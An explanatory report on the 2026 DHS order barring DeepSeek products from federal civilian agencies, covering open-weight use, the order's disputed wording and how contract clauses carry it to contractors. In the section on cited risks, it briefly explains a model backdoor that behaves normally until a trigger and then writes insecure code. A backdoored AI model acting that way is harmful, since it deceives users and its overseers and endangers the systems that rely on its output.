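# The 2026 federal ban on DeepSeek and its effect on US companies' use of Chinese AI models

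## Open-weight models, DeepSeek and the events before the order

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, and to remove any already on their computer systems. The order became public on 19 October 2026. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times reported in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Within days of the disclosure, however, experts suggested that the order might discourage American companies from using Chinese AI models more widely.

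A company can use DeepSeek through a phone app, which sends everything the user types to China. It can also download the model and run it on a server in the United States that has no connection to China.

### Open weights and the four ways of using them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer sets them by training the model on huge amounts of text, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and usually modify. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, and the copy will keep working whatever happens to the developer.

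What a user may do with the weights depends on the licence. DeepSeek releases its main models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. The name misleads people, and the Tennessee AI Advisory Council explained in its *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had neither tested nor endorsed the models. Other developers attach conditions to their licences, which affect who gets paid.

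One explanation for why Chinese laboratories give away expensive models is a shortage of chips. Since 2022, US export controls have limited the advanced AI chips they can buy, so a laboratory may not have the hardware to serve every customer itself. An expert who spoke to Scientific American for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argued that publishing the weights gets round this, because other companies then run the model on computers they have already paid for, but did not think the chip controls were the whole explanation.

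An American company has four ways to use a model of this kind. The simplest is the developer's own service, either the chatbot app or the API (application programming interface), which lets a company's software send text to the model and get an answer back. The developer receives everything the user enters and all of the fees. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores user data on servers in China and handles it under Chinese law, The Star reported in *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025). The Tennessee council listed keystroke patterns and device details among the data that leave the user's machine. The DeepSeek app is free to download, but API customers pay by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a post by the software developer Simon Willison, gives a typical price for a model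 from another Chinese company, Moonshot, which charges $2 per million tokens sent in and $10 per million that come back.

A company can also get the same model from an American cloud host. The host downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access through its own API, so the customer's data go to the host. In an early example from January 2025, thousands of Defense Department staff were using a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an authorised American platform that did not connect them directly to Chinese servers, while the Pentagon was blocking DeepSeek's website. This account comes from Ask Sage's founder, who had a commercial interest in the platform, but it matches how such hosting normally works.

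Under the MIT licence, a company that hosts DeepSeek's models owes DeepSeek nothing. Moonshot introduced different terms in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3. The licence, quoted in Willison (2026), applies to any business that sells access to models and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it makes commercial use of the model or anything derived from it. Moonshot has been asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals, according to an August 2026 Reuters report summarised in the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, and the chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed having a commercial agreement with Moonshot, without giving a percentage. According to Interconnected, another newsletter, a host that once only downloaded a file now has a contractual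 relationship with a Chinese company, which exposes it to new regulatory risk. This seems to make hosts easier for Washington to regulate, since a government can forbid a payment or a contract much more easily than it can track down copies of a file.

A company that self-hosts runs the downloaded weights on computers it owns or rents, so it needs no outside host and sends no data to the developer. The MIT licence requires no payment, and the Kimi K3 clause on hosting businesses does not apply to a company that runs the model only for its own use. The obstacle is hardware. Moonshot's largest model has three trillion parameters, which fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so running it takes a group of expensive chips working together. Smaller models need much less hardware and are easy to overlook. According to The Star, military personnel began downloading an earlier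 DeepSeek release onto their workstations in the autumn of 2024, and security teams raised no concern because they had not realised where it came from.

Last, a company may buy a product whose maker has built it on a Chinese model. Usually the maker has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the maker's own data to do a particular job well. American start-ups increasingly work this way because Chinese models are cheap, as Axios reported in *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic*. The customer's data go to the product's maker and then to wherever the maker runs the model, and the customer may not know which model that is. Tennessee's council warned in March 2025 that software the state trusted might contain code derived from DeepSeek models, or might pass data to DeepSeek's servers in China through the API. DeepSeek receives both data and money when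 a product uses its API, but neither when the product only contains derived code, for which its licence requires no payment.

The main complaint in the first months of 2025 was that user data end up in China. That is true of the developer's own service and of products that call it behind the scenes, but not of weights run on an American server. A company that hosts the model itself would need another reason to stop using it, such as distrust of the weights or worry about what its customers and the government will think.

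### DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, and the hedge fund High-Flyer owns and finances it. The company was little known in the United States until 20 January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. DeepSeek had said that training its model cost about $5.6 million, a small fraction of what American laboratories were spending. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%, a loss of some $600 billion in market value (Stars and Stripes, 2025). DeepSeek has continued to publish weights, including those of its V4 models in April 2026.

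Three other developers come up often in the debate over the order. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and Zhipu, also of Beijing, makes the GLM models. *免费的代价* ("The price of free"), from the Chinese business site TMTPost, lists both firms and MiniMax among developers that have begun using their licences to charge customers abroad. The third developer, the e-commerce and cloud computing group Alibaba, makes Qwen. It has published the weights of many Qwen models but kept the most advanced version on its own cloud, and by August 2026 it was preparing licence terms like Moonshot's for its next large release.

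DeepSeek is the best known of the four, but by the time its ban became public it no longer had the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and it scored above both DeepSeek's newest model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights followed in early November. An American company that wanted to drop DeepSeek could therefore move to another Chinese model without losing quality. The order names only one developer, so if companies abandon Chinese models as a group, they will be reacting to more than its terms.

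### Restrictions on DeepSeek from January 2025

Government restrictions began within days of R1's release. The first was an email on 24 January 2025 that told some US Navy personnel not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity". Headlines called it a Navy ban, but according to TechSpot, the email originally went to fewer than 40 people before it circulated more widely. A Navy spokesman told Stars and Stripes that it only reminded sailors of existing guidance against publicly accessible AI programs, with DeepSeek as the latest example. Later lists of DeepSeek bans, including Tennessee's, still name the Navy. This matters to the larger question because people outside government responded to the press's description of the rule, which was broader than the rule itself.

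The Pentagon's network agency moved to block DeepSeek's website late on 28 January, after staff had been connecting to it for at least two days, but the block did not work consistently at first. That same week, the House of Representatives' administrative office told congressional staff that DeepSeek was not authorised for official use. On 31 January, NASA's chief AI officer barred employees from putting agency data into DeepSeek or opening it on agency devices and networks because its servers were outside the United States, according to CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China's DeepSeek* (2025).

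States acted at the same time. Tennessee blocked DeepSeek on government devices and networks on 30 January. Texas banned it from state-issued devices a day later, and the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) shows that the state targeted Chinese AI apps as a class from the start. Freifeld's Reuters article *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (2025) reports that by mid-March Virginia and New York also had device bans, and Commerce Department bureaus had told staff not to download or open any DeepSeek application or website. Reuters could not establish how far such bans extended across the federal government, because they were set out in separate memos and emails rather than a single rule.

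Nearly all of these measures dealt with the app and the website, mainly out of concern about data. By August 2025, Energy Department guidance also prohibited DeepSeek's downloadable weights on the department's own devices, on equipment bought with its money and on anything connected to its networks, according to *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, by two University of Idaho officials, Ewart and Nomura (2025). The officials responded by blocking DeepSeek's website and API across the whole university network and telling employees to delete any copies they had downloaded. This went well beyond what the guidance, as they described it, required. They said they did it to keep the university eligible for federal research funding. A university that relies partly on federal grants is closer to a government contractor than to an independent business, so the episode is weak evidence about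 companies with no federal income. It does show how an institution can find a blanket ban simpler than working out which of its devices the rule covers.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering broader rules. In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. In June members of both parties and both chambers introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would require a public list of AI models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, updated every 180 days, and would bar federal agencies from buying or using the listed models without special approval. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* describes both bills. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours restrictions, doubted that the government had enough AI specialists to run such a system.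 Its *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025) points to the federal ban on Chinese drones, where officials had complained of long waits for waivers.

Congress enacted narrower restrictions in the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025 and contains two provisions on DeepSeek. The first, archived in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal from military systems of any AI developed by DeepSeek, High-Flyer or companies in which High-Flyer holds at least 20%. It also restricts defence contractors. For other Chinese developers, it requires the Secretary only to "consider" similar guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the section by summarising it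 as an outright ban on AI from China and three other countries.

Section 1532 defines the AI it covers by who developed it, so it applies to DeepSeek's weights even on an American server. It is less clear whether it covers a model that another company has fine-tuned from those weights, since the definition mentions only DeepSeek's own AI and its successors. The second provision, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, deals with the intelligence agencies and their contractors. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from national security systems. That wording seems much more likely to mean the app than the weights.

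Civilian agencies had only their separate memos. In early 2026, Axios noted that the Pentagon was moving to label Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk, while DeepSeek had no such label.

The July order filled that gap. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and it excludes national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology, so it applies to at least some of the products the Tennessee council had worried about.

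The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS didn't file the public notice until 19 October, and the Federal Register published it the next day (EconoTimes, *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products*, 2026). Private companies therefore had no public ban to react to for nearly three months, and any effect on them presumably starts in late October. Chen's *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had released a new model a couple of days before the notice appeared. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro four days after the notice. A company that changed models that autumn may have been responding to one of these releases rather than to the ban.

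## What the order forbids and which products it covers

FASCSA, the Act behind the order, became law on 21 December 2018, according to Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk*. No official used it to issue an order against a supplier for more than six years.

### How an order under the 2018 Act comes about

The Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies, reviews suppliers that might pose a risk. If it decides against a supplier, it sends a recommendation to three officials, each of whom can issue an order for one part of the government. The Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Defense covers defence agencies and the Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies, according to Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*. The supplier can contest the recommendation before an order is issued and challenge the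 order in court afterwards.

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first FASCSA order in July 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The order took effect on 11 July and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) reports that the Director's office did not publish it until 15 September. On 18 September, the General Services Administration said it had removed Acronis products from GSA Advantage, the government's online shopping site. Mayer Brown read the order as the end of a long period in which the Federal Acquisition Security Council had done little.

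The DeepSeek order has the same two parts as the Acronis order, an exclusion and a removal. Secretary Mullin issued it after reviewing the council's recommendation and its supporting evidence, and sent a copy to Russell Vought, the White House budget director. Mullin could issue the order only for civilian agencies. One of the other two officials with authority under the Act would have to issue a DeepSeek order for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, although Congress had already restricted DeepSeek there through the defence act of December 2025.

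### What civilian agencies must do

The exclusion bars agencies from buying from DeepSeek or its affiliates. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the order at length, it applies to agencies' lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces. Agencies often buy from resellers through these channels, so an American distributor presumably cannot keep offering a DeepSeek product there, even though DeepSeek is not the seller.

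Agencies must immediately remove products made by DeepSeek and its affiliates from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception. Until they have finished, DHS encourages but does not require them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls against data theft, and flag unusual activity.

*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the departments affected include the Treasury, State and Justice. The order doesn't cover national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence, which only people with special clearance may see, so it doesn't apply to every computer in a civilian department.

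Several agencies had already blocked DeepSeek's app and website in 2025, so there may have been little of either left to remove. A DeepSeek model inside third-party software is harder to find, because an agency won't know it is there unless the vendor discloses it or someone investigates. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) described such products as a major tracking challenge.

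The two halves of the order also seem to differ in reach. In Bot Mutiny's account, the exclusion covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, and only the removal also covers third-party products. Other accounts make this distinction less clear. EconoTimes, for example, described a single restriction that applies to both purchases and existing systems and extends to third-party products. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, described the purchasing ban as covering the products and services of DeepSeek's parent company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, which is closer to Bot Mutiny's account.

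If Bot Mutiny's version is right, it seems to have three consequences, though these are inferences. An agency gains nothing by buying a third-party product built on DeepSeek to run on its own systems, because it would have to remove the product at once. An American company that makes such a product does not become an excluded supplier, so it can still sell the agency other things. The difference matters most for purchases that don't involve an agency's systems. Suppose a consultant uses an analysis tool built on DeepSeek to write a report for the Treasury, and delivers only the report. The Treasury has no software to remove and has bought nothing from DeepSeek, so whether the consultant may use the tool depends on the acquisition clause that applies the order to contracts.

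### Dates and exceptions

An agency that wants to keep a covered product must ask in writing within 60 days after the order is issued. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function or a national interest, and describe any other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian networks, approves or refuses the request in writing.

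It is unclear when the 60 days began. The deadline was 22 September if they ran from the order's listed date of 24 July, but agencies would have until 19 December if they ran from formal publication on 20 October. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reported that DHS filed the public notice 87 days after the July date. According to Bot Mutiny, DHS does not explain in the notice how the 60 days relate to that date.

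Johnson's article differs on both points, dating Mullin's letter to 26 June and reporting that agencies must submit requests 60 days in advance. Mullin might have signed the letter in June and released it in July, though neither Johnson nor Bot Mutiny suggests this. The July date has better support because *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026), from the dispute-tracking site the Dispute Index, also gives 24 July and cites the signed appendix. A 60-day window that began on either date had closed before the public knew about the order.

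The delay in making the order public matters more to vendors than to agencies. Agencies presumably received the order in the summer and could have asked for exceptions then. Unless a customer told it about the order, a vendor whose product contained a DeepSeek model could not have urged an agency to apply on its behalf. The Acronis order also stayed out of public view for about two months, so the delay alone doesn't show that DHS treated DeepSeek unusually.

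### The risks DHS cites

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", or ways they could harm federal systems. Most of those he listed concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence agencies wide access to private companies' infrastructure. When someone opens an account, DeepSeek collects personal information and may track the user's device. Anything a federal employee or vendor types into the service may go to China, and DHS thinks it could yield useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes.

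DHS limited its passage on personal information, which Woollacott quotes, to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models". Neither this risk nor the one from Chinese legal powers arises when an agency runs the weights on its own server, but both arise when it uses a third-party product that calls DeepSeek's API.

DHS cited research that had found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iOS app, and the order's footnotes include an analysis of the app by the mobile security company NowSecure. These vulnerabilities are not evidence of a fault in the model's weights, because badly written app code can expose a user's data whichever model the app uses. An agency does not need the app to use the weights.

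Only one of the reported risks applies directly to the weights. DHS wrote, "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." A file of numbers does nothing until other software loads it, so ordinary malware would probably have to arrive in code packaged with the model. A subtler risk is a backdoor, in which the developer trains the model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger and then do something harmful, such as write insecure code. Moving the model to an American server would not remove a backdoor, so this risk does not depend on where the data go. DHS raised malware and vulnerabilities only as possibilities, and the footnotes that Bot Mutiny describes cite sources including DeepSeek's privacy policy and a congressional committee's report, but no test that found malware in the weights.

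Johnson pointed out that the stated concerns about privacy and mass data collection could also apply to other models, including American ones, since nearly all of them take in whatever the user types. DeepSeek's service differs from an American one because its data collection is combined with Chinese law, but the same is true of services from Moonshot and Alibaba, which DHS left out of the order.

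DHS also did not rely on the accusation that DeepSeek copied American models. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from leading American models to train their own. The order is dated July, so it could not have cited that advisory. The Chinese foreign ministry rejected the security reasoning when the order became public.

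The Dispute Index notes that the order covers more than the hosted service, although the order's discussion of risk is mostly about that service. DHS may have included third-party products as a margin of safety, or because it thought the malware risk was reason enough on its own. Neither explanation settles which of these products the wording covers.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

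No account of the order reports a definition of this phrase, and two of its terms are ambiguous. "Implementation" could mean DeepSeek's hosted service or any running copy of one of its models. "Developed using" could mean that the product is built on the model, or that someone used the model while making the product.

Journalists resolved the ambiguity in different ways, apparently without noticing it. The Korea Times wrote of third-party products "using DeepSeek implementations", which drops the word "developed" and suggests that the model must be in use in the product. Woollacott wrote that the ban covers any technology "built with the aid of" DeepSeek's models, which would include products that no longer contain a DeepSeek model. EconoTimes referred more cautiously to "some third-party services". Vendors who read different articles could reach different conclusions about what they may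 sell.

Under the narrow reading used here, the order covers a third-party product only if the product contains a DeepSeek model, altered or not, or sends requests to one. Under the broad reading, the order covers a product if anyone used a DeepSeek model in making it. The table applies both readings to five kinds of product on a civilian agency's system. Its answers are inferences from the quoted wording, not rulings by DHS or CISA.

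| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's weights on an American server | Covered | Covered |
| A model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | Covered | Covered |
| Another developer's model distilled from DeepSeek's outputs | Not covered | Covered |
| Software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | Not covered | Covered |
| A product that offers DeepSeek among other models | Covered until the vendor takes DeepSeek out | Covered, possibly even afterwards |

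**DeepSeek's weights on an American server.** If an agency downloads the weights and runs them itself, it probably has a DeepSeek product on its system, and the phrase about third parties hardly matters. If it rents the model from an American cloud host, the host is the third party, and the order's wording suggests that it covers the host's service too. DHS wrote "DeepSeek-hosted instances" for DeepSeek's own service and "implementations" for third-party products, and it also expressed concern about the models themselves. The best argument for excluding the host's service, however, is that "implementations" means DeepSeek's own service, where most of the stated risks lie. None of the reported passages limits the order to "the DeepSeek application", the wording that AGORA records for the intelligence agencies, so an agency would take a considerable risk by keeping the weights without an exception.

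**A fine-tuned derivative** still runs on what DeepSeek trained, because fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing parameters or adds a small set of new ones. A backdoor might also survive the process. The order covers third parties' own products, so a vendor gains little by arguing that a model with a new name and new behaviour is its own product. Here the DHS wording seems clearer than that of Section 1532 of the defence act. But that wording sets no threshold for how much of DeepSeek's model has to remain, so it is harder to tell whether it covers a model whose developer merged DeepSeek's weights with those of several other models or kept only a few layers.

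Whether the order covers a model distilled from DeepSeek's outputs depends on how broadly the order is read. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The new model can imitate the original without containing any of its parameters, and under the narrow reading the absence of those parameters is enough to exclude it. Under the broad reading, the order covers the new model because the developer used a DeepSeek implementation to produce training material, even if an American company made the model and runs it in Virginia.

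Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. The order covers all six because they are DeepSeek's own products, however the disputed phrase is interpreted, even though two of them were built from Meta's weights.

The broad reading would be very hard to apply to everyone else's distilled models. AI-generated text is common in training data, and a developer may not know that some of it came from DeepSeek. The data risks DHS described do not pass to the new model, because nothing in it connects to DeepSeek. The training text might pass on other flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code or give slanted answers. The agencies behind the September advisory clearly believe that outputs can transfer valuable abilities from one model to another. That gives the broad reading some support, but it is a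 weak basis for removing an American model, particularly as the advisory came after the order and concerned copying in the opposite direction.

The literal wording most favours the broad reading for software written with DeepSeek's help. Programmers routinely say they developed an application using a tool that is not part of the application. If a vendor's engineer asked DeepSeek for one function in 2025, the whole program could count as a product developed using DeepSeek. Cancelling the vendor's DeepSeek account would not fix this, since the program's history would stay the same. The vendor might have to rewrite the function, and it is unclear from the wording whether even that would be enough.

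The word "implementations" supports the narrow reading. DHS could have written "developed using DeepSeek", and the extra word suggests that the product itself uses the model. The order also requires agencies to remove what it covers from their systems and, in the meantime, to watch for data leaving those systems. Those steps make sense for a running model or a product that contacts one, but not much sense for a payroll program containing forty lines of code written by DeepSeek, which an engineer may since have checked and rewritten. DHS could still worry about security flaws in such code, but agencies would normally look for those by testing the program, regardless of who or what wrote it.

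The difficulty of enforcement supports the same reading. An agency can ask a vendor which models its product uses and get a verifiable answer. But it can't reliably tell which model helped write a piece of code, and much commercial software includes free components written by people whose methods the vendor doesn't know. If DHS had intended the order to cover how code was written, it would probably have given agencies more than 60 days and a way to find out. This is an argument from practicality, however, and a cautious lawyer may not want to risk a client's federal sales on it.

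Some platforms let users choose among models from a dozen developers, including DeepSeek. A civilian agency with such a platform would have to stop using DeepSeek on either reading of the order. It is less clear whether the agency would also have to stop using the rest of the platform, because the order refers to products and services, not features within them.

Under the narrow reading, the vendor can comply simply by removing DeepSeek from the version it supplies to the government, so that the product neither contains a DeepSeek model nor contacts one. Hiding the option from the menu might not be enough if the software could still send requests to DeepSeek. Under the broad reading, the vendor would also have to consider whether its engineers had used DeepSeek to build or test other parts of the platform. If they had, switching the option off would not make the product compliant.

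The Acronis order raised fewer problems of this kind because it defined the covered articles as all Acronis products and services, so an agency could start with the manufacturer's name. For DeepSeek, an agency has to find out what each product contains and, on the broad reading, how the vendor made it.

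## What the order requires of government contractors

The order binds federal agencies. Contractors have to follow it only because of a clause in their contracts, and that clause differs from the order in scope and start date. The clause also determines whether a consultant may use a tool built on DeepSeek to write a report for the Treasury if the consultant delivers only the report.

### The clause and its replacement

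The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, contains standard clauses that the government's contracting officers put into each contract. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2023) added a clause for FASCSA orders, 52.204-30, effective 4 December 2023. There were no such orders for the next year and a half.

By the time of the DeepSeek order, several agencies had replaced the earlier FASCSA clause. In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole FAR. The FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, moved the FASCSA rules into a new Part 40, along with bans on TikTok, Kaspersky software, certain foreign drones and Huawei equipment. *FAR Overhaul*, the council's text of the new part, directs contracting officers to use clause 52.240-91. Agencies have adopted the new text through class deviations, such as the Treasury Department's *RFO Deviation Part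 40* and DHS's *RFO Deviation Part 40*, which let them depart from the official FAR until formal rulemaking takes place. Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy (2026), a Pentagon office, issued a revised version for defence contracts in July 2026.

The March 2026 edition of the official FAR still contains the December 2023 clause, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Prohibition* (2023), rather than the new one. A contractor may therefore have the old clause in one contract and the new one in another, and needs to check the clause number in each. The ban is almost the same in both clauses, but the reporting deadlines differ.

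### From the bid to the 72-hour report

A company's duties start when it bids. By submitting an offer under the new rules, it states that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and does not propose to provide or use anything that an applicable FASCSA order prohibits. A bidder that cannot say this must disclose the product, who made it, what it does and whether a compliant alternative exists. The contracting officer may then seek a waiver or give the contract to another company.

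The reasonable inquiry covers information a company already has, and neither version of the clause requires an audit. Purchasing records would probably be enough for telecommunications equipment. They are less useful for open-weight models, because an engineer can download one for free and the only trace may be in a code repository or a server log. The company has those records too, so a search of its invoices alone might not be a reasonable inquiry. A company does not seem to be required to ask every supplier which models they use, but it can't ignore the information if a supplier provides it.

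Once the company has the contract, it may not provide the government with a prohibited product or service, or use one in performing the contract. The ban applies to nearly every kind of information technology, including cloud services, so it covers AI models. DHS orders apply to contracts awarded by civilian agencies, while the Pentagon issues orders for its own contracts, so the DeepSeek order does not normally affect a contract with the Army.

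The main exception is for contracts that many agencies can order from, such as the catalogue contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA). The new rules require the awarding agency to apply all three officials' orders to these contracts. A company that sells through a GSA catalogue would have to withdraw a DeepSeek product even if its only customers there were military units.

In 2025, the Acronis order spread beyond the agencies it originally covered. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide for contractors by the law firm PilieroMazza, explained that the order covered only the intelligence agencies and systems for compartmented intelligence. Yet GSA, which is not an intelligence agency, soon notified contractors that the order applied to them, according to an article in the National Law Review. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, described the ban as covering sales to agencies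 that were subject to the order or had "otherwise adopted it".

A FASCSA order issued after the government has invited bids applies to the resulting contract only if the contracting officer adds it. The agency office that needs the product decides whether the order should be added, and the contracting officer then has up to six months to modify the contract or must record why that was impossible. If a Treasury office made its decision on 20 October 2026, the day the Federal Register published the DeepSeek order, its contractor might not come under the ban until April 2027. The Treasury's own duty to remove DeepSeek products does not depend on this change to the contract, so it may have to take a product off its systems while the contract still allows the vendor to supply it. Other terms of the contract would determine who pays for the unused months.

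The duty to report also starts before the contracting officer adds the order. At least once every three months, a contractor must search the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's contracting database, for the phrase "FASCSA order". If it finds a new order that could affect its supply chain, it must make another reasonable inquiry and report any affected product it has supplied or used during the contract.

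Under the old clause, the contractor had three business days to send a first report, then ten more to describe what it had done to prevent the use of the product and what else it would do. The new clause requires a single, more detailed report within 72 hours, and another within 72 hours if the contractor later learns something that was missing. A company that discovers a DeepSeek model in its product on a Friday afternoon would have had until Wednesday under the old clause but has only until Monday afternoon under the new one.

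A contractor can ask its contracting officer about a waiver, but only an agency can apply for one. Applications go to the official who issued the order unless the order names someone else, and the DeepSeek order names CISA. The order's 60-day limit makes a waiver harder to get. Even if the later of the two possible deadlines, 19 December 2026, applies, a contractor that first finds DeepSeek in its product the following January will probably be too late.

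Finally, the contractor must include the substance of the clause in all its subcontracts and "other contractual instruments", including those for ordinary commercial products and services. Each subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers, a requirement called flow-down, so a company that has never dealt with the government can come under the ban. A subcontractor doesn't have to search SAM every three months, but it does have to report what it finds or hears.

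Accounts of the DeepSeek order do not establish whether or when DHS entered it in SAM. The Acronis order did not appear there until 18 September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis, so contractors could not have found it by searching SAM during its first ten weeks in force. If DHS entered the DeepSeek order when it published the notice, a contractor that had last searched on 1 October would not have to search again until about New Year. The government can also apply an order that is not in SAM by naming it in the invitation to bid.

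A search may not reveal every affected product either. Mondaq reproduces the Acronis entry, which names the company and refers to its subsidiaries and affiliates. A similar entry for DeepSeek would help a contractor find DeepSeek's own products, but not an American program that contains a DeepSeek model but carries another name.

These delays affect how soon anyone could measure the order's effect. Some contractors will have reacted to the news in October, while others may have no formal reason to act until well into 2027.

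### Use in the contract and use in the company

Both versions of the clause prohibit use "as part of the performance of the contract". This is narrower than the meaning of "use" in section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, a point stressed in an earlier National Law Review analysis. Contractors can continue to use DeepSeek for work unrelated to their federal contracts.

Section 889 contains two bans. The first stops agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, or certain equipment from three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, and works much like a FASCSA exclusion. The second stops agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. The Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) contains the new clause in full and lists the second ban among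 those that apply "regardless of connection to contract".

A company with one small federal contract might use a Huawei router to run the network in a warehouse where it does no government work. Unless an exception applies, it would have to replace the router, get a waiver or give up the contract. But it could run DeepSeek in the same warehouse without breaching the FASCSA clause.

The two bans also treat subcontractors differently. A prime contractor, meaning one that deals directly with the government, must pass the FASCSA ban on to its subcontractors, but not section 889's company-wide ban. Section 889 covers all of the prime contractor's business, while a FASCSA order covers the government's work throughout the supply chain. If Congress wanted to push DeepSeek out of private business without banning it there, the section 889 design would be much more powerful, since many large American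 companies have at least one federal contract.

Clause 52.240-91 limits FASCSA orders to contract work. A contractor could easily miss this limit when reading the list of bans in Part 40 of the rewritten rules, which includes FASCSA orders. The list opens by forbidding agencies to contract with companies that "operate, provide, and/or use" products in violation of the bans. Read alone, that passage might suggest that a company would lose its contracts for having DeepSeek anywhere in the company. But the same sentence refers readers to clause 52.240-91 for the scope of each ban.

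Contract work can be hard to separate from other work, especially with general-purpose AI. A company's engineers may use the same coding assistant for every customer, and its managers may use the same program to summarise all their meetings. The National Law Review's article on Acronis concluded that, until the FAR Council clarifies this, contractors can only speculate about which uses the clause prohibits and which they must report.

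The wording of the reporting duty adds to the doubt. The ban covers use "as part of" performing the contract, but a contractor must report products used "during contract performance". Taken literally, that could include a chatbot that the marketing department uses for other work while the contract is running. The narrower meaning is more likely, because it would be strange to require reports of uses that the clause allows. A cautious company may still find it easier to stop using the chatbot than to get a legal opinion.

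In most cases, a consultant who delivers only a report still violates the clause if the analysis tool runs DeepSeek's weights or calls its API. The consultant is using something DeepSeek produced to perform the contract, which the clause prohibits even though no DeepSeek product reaches the Treasury's systems.

The case is less certain if the tool's maker has fine-tuned the model. According to Bot Mutiny, only the order's removal requirement covers third-party products, and the consultant's laptop is not an agency system, so the consultant could argue that the order doesn't prohibit the tool. Two good replies are that the clause applies to removal orders as well as exclusions, and that a fine-tuned model still contains much of what DeepSeek produced. The federal ban on Kaspersky, a Russian security company, avoids this problem by expressly covering products with components that Kaspersky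 developed "in whole or in part".

Some institutions apply the same supplier bans to all their work, whether or not it is federally funded. Georgia Tech's *Prohibited Agreements with Huawei, ZTE Corp, Hytera, Hangzhou Hikvision, Dahua* is a university-wide list that started with the companies in section 889. It included DeepSeek and Alibaba by July 2025, a year before the DHS order. The university added Acronis on 30 October 2025, six weeks after the order against it appeared in SAM, although that order covered only intelligence work. The list gives no reason for these three entries. Some may have been necessary, because Georgia Tech does a lot of defence research.

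### Other rules for contractors

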